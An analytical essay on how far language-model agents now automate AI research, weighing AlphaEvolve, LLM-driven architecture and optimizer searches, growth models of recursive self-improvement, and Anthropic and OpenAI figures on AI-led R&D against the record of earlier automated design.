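AlphaEvolve's best-documented contribution to AI training is a faster version of a kernel, a small routine that runs constantly while Google trains its Gemini models. The system found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. According to Google DeepMind, this made the kernel 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of the total training time, the kernel had taken up about 5% of it, and even an instantaneous kernel could not have saved more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1%.

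The other effects are similar in size or harder to measure. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve wrote for Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and had been in use for more than a year by May 2025. Optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

This comes closer to compounding than any of the earlier work. NASNet's classifiers were not used in the next search, whereas the faster kernel helps train the models that run AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve does better with a better language model, while FunSearch had gained nothing from larger ones. So AlphaEvolve's output can improve the process that produced it. But the 1% gain is very small, and Google has not shown that it sped up a later round of design.

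A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed more uses. Google's chip designers had put one of the system's circuit designs into the next generation of TPUs, and AlphaEvolve had taken two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. The update has no new figure for Gemini's training. The difference between Klarna's doubling and Gemini's 1% may mean that the large gains are in code that fewer specialists have already optimized.

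All these figures come from Google, which now sells the system. Google announced a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and opened the system to all of them in July 2026. Outside users can therefore test it, but they can't check the Gemini figure.

### Who draws the menu now?

In the older work on image networks, people did most of the design work by defining the search space before the search began. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a language model to define the search space, then runs a conventional search within it.

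Their system, AgentNAS, starts by asking a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments) to propose networks together with training recipes. Each candidate trains for 30% of its planned length, and at most an hour, on one older graphics card. After each round, the system gives the model the updated scores. After up to 160 candidates, it trains the best eight in full and keeps the one with the best validation score.

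The model then turns this winner into a search space. It keeps the overall plan, such as the depth, and divides the network into up to 20 slots, each with up to eight interchangeable parts. That allows up to 8<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, networks, roughly the number of strings that could describe one NASNet cell. The ageing evolution method behind AmoebaNet then tries up to 160 of these.

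Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, including sound tagging, fluid flow and predicting the result of a chess game from the board. It had the best score on 11 of them, and the network proposed by the language model beat the best published result on 10 before any slot search. For seven tasks, they hid the name and subject so that the language model could not recall a known solution, and it recognised only the chess task.

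Those scores come from single runs. The team repeated everything with ten random seeds on six of the tasks, and the averages are less impressive. AgentNAS was ahead of the best published result on two tasks, almost level on one and behind on three.

The search space still matters more than the search strategy, but a language model now designs that space for each task. Within the model's spaces, random search and evolution each won three of the six tasks. Random search did far better there than in einspace, a very broad space that people had written as a grammar. On a task made from tiled CIFAR-10 photographs, 160 random trials in the model's space gave 11.3% error, against 69.1% for 1,000 random trials in einspace.

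The slot search added less. With ten seeds, it improved significantly on the model's first winner in three of the six tasks, and only one of those improvements remained significant under the strictest correction for testing six tasks at once. On a fluid-flow task, the model's alternatives all kept the same key operation, so the search had nothing useful to choose from. Weaker language models sometimes wrote slots that did not work at all.

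Jeong and colleagues also ran a control that many earlier papers lacked: they used 160 trials to tune only the training recipe of the first network the model proposed. This lowered the error on the tiled photographs from 69.6% to 57.2%, while 160 trials that could also change the network lowered it to 11.2%. Architecture mattered more than the recipe on five of the six tasks. Yang and colleagues had found the reverse on CIFAR-10, probably because they drew their networks from a space that contained almost no bad ones.

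### A swarm with a fixed menu

Loo and Braga-Neto (2026), in *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, measured what the language model itself contributes to designing neural operators, which are networks that predict the solutions of equations from physics. Their 16 simulated laboratories propose, train and review designs for 20 rounds. People fixed the menu of five kinds of block.

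For comparison, the researchers replaced the language model with simple rules for proposing and voting, and gave both versions the same training budget and random seeds. Over three runs on each of five problems, the two versions' accuracies were statistically indistinguishable. The runs with the language model took two to four times as long.

Loo and Braga-Neto see the benefit in the designs, because the model produced compact mixtures of block types where the rules often settled on a single type. On the Navier–Stokes problem (fluid motion), the model's networks averaged 2.2 million weights, against 5.6 million for the rule-based ones. But the model's networks were larger on three of the five problems, so the claim of compactness is weak. The model also combined types in 99.8% of its decisions partly because the prompt asked it to preserve diversity.

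The study used a fairly small open model, and a stronger one might have found more. Still, the result fits the earlier record. When people have already picked a handful of good parts, a clever way of combining them adds little.

### A family tree of networks

The search method may matter again when designs are not limited to a fixed set of options. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to propose networks and another to write the code, with no starting network and no list of parts. The system arranges its designs in a tree, where each child is a modification of its parent, and has to decide which branch to develop next.

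Suppose three branches contain five designs each, scored from 0 to 1:

| Branch | Scores | Best score | Average | Average of the top 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one lucky design | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| B, steady | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C, good or bad | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

A system that follows the best score develops branch A, and one that follows the average develops branch B. EvoTreeNAD uses the average of a top fraction, so it would develop C, which often produces good designs. C's failures don't count against it, because a failed design can stay unused. EvoTreeNAD recomputes these values after every trial, so it can return to a branch it left.

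Yu and colleagues compared this rule with three simpler ones on CIFAR-10, using three runs of 100 trials for each rule. Average accuracy was 96.71% when the model was asked for a fresh design every time, 96.77% when the search always continued from the best child, 96.32% when it followed the average, and 97.25% with EvoTreeNAD. EvoTreeNAD's worst run beat the best run of every alternative. This is better evidence for a search strategy than most of the earlier papers offered, although it rests on twelve runs and one small dataset.

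The headline result is less convincing. EvoTreeNAD's best network had an error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10, against 2.08% for ProxylessNAS, an older search method. That is a difference of three images in 10,000, and the EvoTreeNAD network has more weights (7.0 million to 5.7 million). Yu and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the original papers, so the training recipes differ. Yang and colleagues had already reached 1.85% without a search method, by training eight random networks from the DARTS space with every trick in use and taking the best. EvoTreeNAD's search took less than one GPU-day, but the people who designed the DARTS space had already made comparable results available to almost anyone.

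ASI-Arch, a system released in July 2025, produced a larger count. Its developers reported 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours and 106 new state-of-the-art designs, 6% of the trials, for linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation on long texts. The count alone is weak evidence of improvement, because even if every design were no better than the baseline, about 6% could score at least 1.55 standard deviations above it by chance, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Training each winning design several times would better test whether its gain is real.

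### Ten weeks of keep or discard

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent do every step of the research. The agent proposed a hypothesis, wrote the code, submitted the training run, read the result and recorded it in a log. Its task was to design a vision Transformer that compares channels with each other and never compares image patches. The usual tricks for vision Transformers don't apply to such a network, so the agent could not copy a known recipe.

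The experiment ran for about ten weeks and used some 2,400 GPU-hours to test roughly 100 hypotheses. One early idea accounted for about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10. Dozens of hypotheses then achieved little until the researchers let the agent search the literature and change more of the code. Because several things changed at once, it is impossible to tell which helped. On ImageNet, the final network was usable but performed worse than the best existing designs.

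Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of the stagnation on their own rule, under which the agent tested one change at a time and kept it only if the score improved. This is hill climbing, and it fails when two changes help only together. Such an agent would have discarded the longer training that helped Bello and colleagues' ResNets only in combination with RandAugment and label smoothing.

Safdar and Saadeldin published a full list of their interventions, which is rare and useful. They chose the question, expanded the agent's tools, told it at one point to look for structural ideas instead of tuning settings, and moved it to harder datasets. They also gave it five example directions for the last phase, and its hypotheses in that phase included versions of all five. The agent made every detailed decision, but people set much of the direction. The researchers call the work a case study, since it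 was a single run, and it had no random or simple-tuning baseline.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the same rule in a minimal program called autoresearch. An agent edits one training file for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on a single GPU, and keeps the change if the model predicts held-out text better.

Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, added reinforcement learning so that the agent would improve at proposing edits. They measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. After one night, the loss was 2.847 for a hand-written starting configuration, 2.791 for random search over settings, 2.734 for an agent without the extra training, and 2.681 for their agent. Random search achieved about a third of the full gain. The winning edits were a higher learning rate, two more layers, gradient clipping that starts strict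 and then eases, and a known way of normalizing attention.

There are good reasons to distrust these numbers. Jain and colleagues say they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 by adjusting its attention layers, which would require weights that Anthropic has not released. They mention about 300 overnight experiments in the abstract but list 101 in the results. Eight hours is enough for 96 five-minute runs without early stopping. They report stopping 54% of runs early, after 38% of the allotted time on average, which should have made room for about 50% more runs, yet 101 is barely more than 96. Random search was the right comparison, but another group would have to repeat the experiment.

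Even a sound version of the experiment would favour designs that learn quickly. Bello and colleagues had already found that the best way to enlarge a ResNet depends on how long it trains, so an agent can't determine from a five-minute score which changes would still help after a month of training.

### An optimizer search with Muon's parts on the list

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*, ran a search over optimizers that includes matrix operations, which is close to the search that Lion's designers could not run. They wrote a small programming language for update rules that includes running averages, signs, row-by-row scaling and the orthogonalization step that Muon uses. Language models in four roles propose a hypothesis, write candidate rules, test them and review the results. A compiler rejects invalid rules before any training starts.

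When the search stalls, the system may extend the language, but only by combining parts already in it. Li and colleagues set this limit because free-form code from a language model often doesn't run, or runs unstably.

The winner, RS-MR, is a modified Muon. It rescales the rows of the momentum matrix before orthogonalizing it, and then weakens the update for blocks of weights where the current gradient disagrees with the proposed step. One of its two gates multiplies each block by

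$$a=\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\cos}{0.15}\right)$$

where $\cos$ measures the agreement, from −1 to 1. Full agreement gives 0.999 and leaves the update almost unchanged. No relation gives 0.5, and a mild disagreement of −0.2 gives 0.21. PowerSign and AddSign, which Google's search found in 2017, used the same idea of taking larger steps when gradients agree.

Li and colleagues tested 16 optimizers on a language model with 1.1 billion weights, trained for 3,000 steps with nanochat, Karpathy's compact training code. Lower is again better:

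| Optimizer | Final loss (bits per byte) | Behind RS-MR by |
|---|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.798 | |
| Muon | 0.803 | 0.6% |
| AdamW | 0.898 | 12.5% |
| Lion | 0.920 | 15.2% |

RS-MR led Muon at every checkpoint and needed only 0.4% more memory. But the comparison is open to the objections that Wen and colleagues raised against hand-designed optimizers. All the optimizers used the same data, batch size and number of steps, and the main text has no mention of separate tuning for the other optimizers. In the carefully tuned Stanford tests, Lion came close to AdamW and Muon was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, so gaps of 12% or more suggest that the baselines here were weak.

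Part of RS-MR's lead over Muon might come from its smaller steps. Its damping formula divides every update by a number between 1.15 and 1.3, and its gates shrink updates further, much as a lower learning rate would. Running Muon with several learning rates would show how much of the 0.6% lead remains. Li and colleagues also used the same long benchmark to pick RS-MR as the winner and to report its lead, which favours a candidate that got lucky there.

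The run was also short. It used 3.15 billion tokens, or about three per weight, compared with a Chinchilla ratio of close to 20. Li and colleagues say that larger models and longer runs still need to be tested.

The search also can't show whether a machine would have found Muon, because people had already invented the orthogonalization step and Li and colleagues included it in the search language. The system improved slightly on a known optimizer.

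### The four questions, side by side

| System | Who set the limits? | Random or simple baseline? | Held at larger scale? | Used to build the next system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (Gemini kernel) | people wrote the score and marked the code to change | the kernel Google already used | yes, in Gemini's training | yes, it speeds the training of the models behind AlphaEvolve by about 1% |
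| AgentNAS | people set the budget and the kinds of slot, and the model filled them | random search, about equal to evolution | not tested | none reported |
| Loo and Braga-Neto's swarm | people chose five block types | simple rules, equal accuracy | only small physics problems | none reported |
| EvoTreeNAD | people fixed the task and the score, with no menu | fresh designs each time, half a point worse | only small images | none reported |
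| Safdar and Saadeldin's agent | people wrote the brief and suggested directions | none | worked on ImageNet, below the best designs | none reported |
| AutoResearch-RL | people fixed the data, one file and five minutes | random search, worse | not tested | none reported |
| OPTScientist | people wrote the language of parts | standard optimizers, but no random search | one model, short run | none reported |

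Of the old limits, the fixed menu of parts has weakened most. AgentNAS, EvoTreeNAD and the ten-week agent produced layers that nobody had listed in advance. Two of the seven systems still kept a list, because restricting the parts makes candidates more likely to work. In the others, people control the search through the score, the data and the time allowed for a trial.

Each trial still requires a training run, but language-model systems need far fewer trials. NASNet's search trained 20,000 networks for about 2.4 GPU-hours each, while EvoTreeNAD stopped at 300 trials and AgentNAS at 320. With NASNet's total of 48,000 GPU-hours, a 300-trial search could use 160 GPU-hours per trial, which allows a much larger proxy task. The academic teams didn't have that much compute and kept their trials small, so nobody has yet used the reduction in trials to test whether larger trials lead to better designs.

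Overfitting to the score also remains a problem. In a language-recognition task, the first network AgentNAS tried had a test error of 0.32%. The search then cut the validation error in short training runs from 10.0% to 6.0%, but the network it finally chose had a test error of 0.85%. A system that runs continuously has more chances to overfit. Jain and colleagues report 2,147 experiments in a week, all judged on the same held-out text.

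Language models introduce some new problems. They have been trained on papers about the benchmarks, which is why Yu and colleagues masked the names of their datasets and Jeong and colleagues disguised some tasks. This training can also limit an agent. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute part of their agent's caution to its staying close to familiar papers, and part to its avoiding risks after a bold idea had failed. Many of the discoveries so far recombine published techniques, as AutoML-Zero's did.

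Language-model systems also make it easier to misjudge what the machine contributed. When an agent changes the network, the optimizer and the training length in one edit, someone has to separate the effects afterwards to learn which change helped. Loo and Braga-Neto ran into a more basic problem when they first tried a smaller language model. The model kept failing to give usable answers, so their program silently used the simple rules instead. They switched to a larger model and logged all 9,623 calls to be sure that it had made the decisions.

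Better models should help with some of this, though the evidence is mixed. In AgentNAS, the open model Qwen3.6 produced better initial networks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on two of six tasks, but the search spaces it designed contained defective parts, and searching them made the result worse on five of the six.

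## What does the earlier record suggest about automated AI research now?

Most of the language-model systems described so far worked on one network or one optimizer at a time. Inside the companies that build language models, similar agents now read papers, write training code, run experiments and fix them when they crash. There are three defensible views of how far the record from NASNet to Lion applies to these agents. The arguments for these views come from discussions of language models, so applying them to the earlier systems is an inference.

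### A precedent, a poor guide, or a set of conditions

The argument for treating the record as a precedent is that the same pattern recurred. A machine took over a design choice and made a real gain, but independent tests showed the gain to be smaller than first reported, and later searches found little more, even when each trial took a thousandth of the compute. Language models may repeat this pattern on a larger scale, using up the improvements that are easy to find and check and then making little further progress.

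Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They list Andrej Karpathy and the mathematician Terence Tao among those who say that agents have so far picked only low-hanging fruit. Suppose an orchard has 100 apples and the robot can reach 30. Ten robots would pick those 30 ten times as fast, but they could not reach the other 70. The DARTS search space imposed a similar limit, since a faster search could still find only the architectures it contained. The comparison with today's agents is imperfect because NASNet's controller could never choose anything outside its fixed menu, while each new language model may find improvements that the last one could not.

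Others can argue that the record is a poor guide because each earlier tool automated only one choice, so the rest of the research limited the total gain. A language model that can attempt every step leaves no fixed part of the research outside automation. The research also improves the language model itself, which usually makes it a better programmer, whereas improving an image classifier did not make it better at designing classifiers.

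A strong version of this argument appears in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay that predicts the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of it AI. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) describes the usual next step, which is that each generation is better than the last at building its successor and general superintelligence soon follows. He disputes that step. He argues that automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence, because a system can get good at solving problems only if it has a source of problems, and the only source is slow contact with the real world. His objection leaves open whether AI research itself would speed up.

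The third view is that the outcome depends on measurable conditions, namely how much of the work AI does, how much compute each trial takes, whether small-scale findings hold up in large runs, and whether the next system does better research because of them. NASNet's networks never helped with the next search. VeLO was built to help develop its successors, but it lost its advantage on large models and trained other optimizers no better than Adam did. On this view, the old systems stalled because they did not meet particular conditions, and a new system that met all of them would behave differently.

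### The growth model behind the dispute

Economists have a model of invention that makes the disagreement more exact. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, starts from a version that Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed to reach a given capability halves. The left side is the growth rate of $A$, and $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra effort helps, and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both are 1 and efficiency has quadrupled, the same team makes progress a quarter as fast and would need four times the effort to return to the old pace. Industries from farming to semiconductors have roughly followed this pattern, needing more and more research to keep progress steady.

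AI makes $R$ depend on $A$ in this model, because better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which add to the research effort. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes two opposing effects, with diminishing returns slowing progress and self-improvement speeding it up.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when the push would be strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up while the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. They multiply three links:

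1. **From effort to efficiency.** Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this link at 1.
2. **From efficiency to capability.** Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale.
3. **From capability to effort.** This is how much one more index point adds to research effort, and nobody has measured it well.

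The product of the three links has to exceed 1, so each point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. To get a rough estimate of the actual figure, the team compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Early in 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, while in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56.

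The table follows one improvement in efficiency around the loop, on a logarithmic scale, with 1 as the size of the original improvement.

| Strength of the loop | Original gain | First return | Second | Third | Fourth | Total if it continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 | about 2.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.73 | 2.07 | no limit |

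The loop in the top row behaves much like the laboratory in the ten-week example, whose gains halved each round. Such a loop is still useful because it more than doubles the effect of any growth in staff or compute. A laboratory could therefore double its pace while still being far from self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be strengthening. In a note on the work (METR, 2026), the two who work at the nonprofit METR call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

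Small changes in the inputs can move the result above or below the threshold. In one estimate that the team cites, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a fourfold gain applied only to that third, it would raise total research effort about 1.6 times, or 3% per point. Estimates of yearly growth in efficiency also vary, from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold. With the other inputs unchanged, a 2.5-fold estimate for the largest runs raises the threshold to about 18%, while the tenfold estimate lowers it to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The 9% is also an average, and the latest points may add more than the early ones. If the last four points had doubled research effort, each would have added about 19%.

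### Money, chips and delays

The argument for a faster take-off adds loops that run through money. More capable models earn more revenue, which buys more chips, which train more capable models. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and two other economists developed the general theory in 2026. Halperin also worked on the Cunningham paper, whose formula adds the strengths of the loops together. If each index point also raised a company's budget for training chips by 7%, the money loop would contribute about 0.46. With the 0.56 from research, the total would be just above 1.

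The 7% is only an illustration. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories have paid for most of their growth with investors' money, which depends more on expectations than on current sales. They also expect the economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop.

Limited compute for experiments could weaken the feedback loop in automated AI research. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a month. If agents raise the supply of ideas from 100 to 1,000 and the number of chips stays the same, the laboratory still tests 100. It gains only if the agents choose better ideas or find ways to test them with less compute. How far such improvements can make up for a limited number of chips is unknown, and one study of the question was inconclusive.

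Uneven help from AI could speed up progress briefly before the gains fade, because the parts it doesn't improve limit the total gain. Gemini's faster kernel could save only a little training time for the same reason. If AI improves only one of two parts that each use half the compute, the whole run can never become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, where checking takes a lot of compute. That matches the earlier record, in which speed on a phone chip was a much better target than general accuracy.

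Another formal model, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), adds the delay between an improvement in capability and the better research that results. It also allows for part of the gain to be lost during training and deployment.

### What the companies' own numbers measure

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Its R&D Automation Index, announced in September 2026, rates research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI collaborates or leads in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no task that Claude does with full autonomy.

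IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorting them into 542 categories. One set of Claude models investigated how staff carried out the tasks and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so Anthropic relied on its own models to grade Claude. The index also counts tasks and doesn't measure speed. Even if Claude finished its 26% share instantly and nothing else changed, research would run only 1.35 times as fast.

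Other figures from the company are much larger. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude made code run 52 times as fast in a test on which skilled people managed 4 times. A gain that large is possible only if the starting program ran at under 2% of its maximum speed, whereas a program already at half its maximum can only double. The test is also scored automatically, so architecture search could handle this kind of task too.

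METR provided an outside estimate in November 2026 after examining internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

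| What the figure describes | Size | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a test program after Claude rewrote it | 52 times | Anthropic's own test |
| Staff members' own speed, October 2026 | up to 12 times | informal polls on Slack |
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 average | Anthropic's records |
| Staff productivity with Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 4 times | a staff survey |
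| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, October 2026 | about 2 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The numbers in this table shrink as the measure gets closer to overall progress. METR's staff called the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster individual does not mean a faster company. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the company's use of a staff survey and criticized it for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

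METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the doubling. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that estimate is right, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old one without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This fits Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

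A doubling across a whole company is more than architecture search or learned optimizers achieved. It counts against the narrowest version of the precedent reading, in which AI tools only ever save a percent or so at a time. But it does not show that the gains compound, because in the ten-week example the laboratory with steady gains and the one with halving gains looked identical after the first round. A loop of strength 0.56 is also enough to produce a doubling.

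The size of the figure is also open to doubt. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check but argued that the details would help others go faster. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, though its researchers had changed their minds about this several times and had little confidence in their conclusion.

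OpenAI's published figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's daily use of agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the final jump came when staff gained access to a new model. The chart shows that researchers find agents worth using, but not how much faster the research goes.

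### Agents with an open question

All the measures above favour work that a program can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that a program can't score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credit for graphics chips to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results.

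Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken chip set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

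The agents failed at judgement. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas, but the agents tried them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them after weak results. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automatic reviewers, including a copy of the agent, raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

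This resembles the old problem with proxy tasks. Lion's search would have discarded an optimizer that helped only at large scale, and these agents may have discarded ideas that needed a larger test. The agents had money for larger tests but did not use it, so a larger budget alone would probably not have fixed the problem.

When the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the paper had similar faults. This time the agent spent its $3,000 too quickly, running out in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

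Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research. But the graders' complaints were about basic choices of data and reasoning, so bias is unlikely to explain scores this low.

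The result is compatible with METR's doubling. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants, so people can supply the judgement that the agents lacked. Kirgis and colleagues note that faster AI development may not require fully automated open-ended research. It is less clear how quickly the models' judgement is improving. In Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers on research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But choosing well at one decision point is easier than noticing on the third day that a project needs to start again.

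### Measurements that would separate the readings

If automated AI research follows the earlier record, the share of work that AI leads should rise quickly and then stall at tasks that are hard to check. A continued rise through those tasks would suggest that the record is a poor guide. Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it, and Anthropic's index uses the same scale. An outside evaluator could keep such a list fixed, rate a sample of real work without knowing when it was done, and record how much human time each task still takes.

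The time matters because, as The Decoder reports, code review by people has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Evaluators could also repeat the test by Kirgis and colleagues every few months, using new unpublished questions and mixing in human papers so that graders don't know which papers people wrote.

Earlier machine-designed AI would be a stronger precedent for automated AI research if compute for experiments already limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Answers of 1.1, 1.7 and 2 times would mean that compute is the main limit. Giving teams randomly chosen amounts of compute would be a better test, but an expensive one. It would be cheaper if the test varied the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies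 to publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running models, because almost no data exists on spending to run models.

The earlier searches give a clear model for measuring how well gains transfer to scale. A laboratory could take every change that its agents found in small runs during one quarter and record how much of each gain remains at ten and a hundred times the size, next to the same figures for changes that people found. It should also test a few rejected changes at full scale, since that is the only way to learn what the small trials miss. Transfer matters even if agents become very good at inventing algorithms. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, an algorithm helps only once there is enough training compute to use it, so better algorithms would go unused until compute increased.

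OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this is not in the 81-page technical document for the release. The growth model depends on how much more research a laboratory does because it has a better model. To measure this, a developer could give half its teams the newest model and the other half an older one, with equal compute, and compare what they achieve over several months.

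Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one index point above Opus 4.7, and a 15% difference in research output would be hard to detect. Between models four points apart, the threshold is about 1.75 times, which a company might be able to detect. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and keep publishing its numbers. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company released three measurements in September, covering AI's share of the work, the monitoring of agents, and the division of compute between development and safety. None of them compares models.

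Developers would also need to record how long an improvement takes to reach the researchers who build the next model. With a loop of strength 1.2, each cycle's gain is 20% larger than the last. The size of the gains doubles in a year if a cycle takes three months, but grows by less than a tenth in a year if a cycle takes two years, which outsiders would struggle to tell from ordinary progress.
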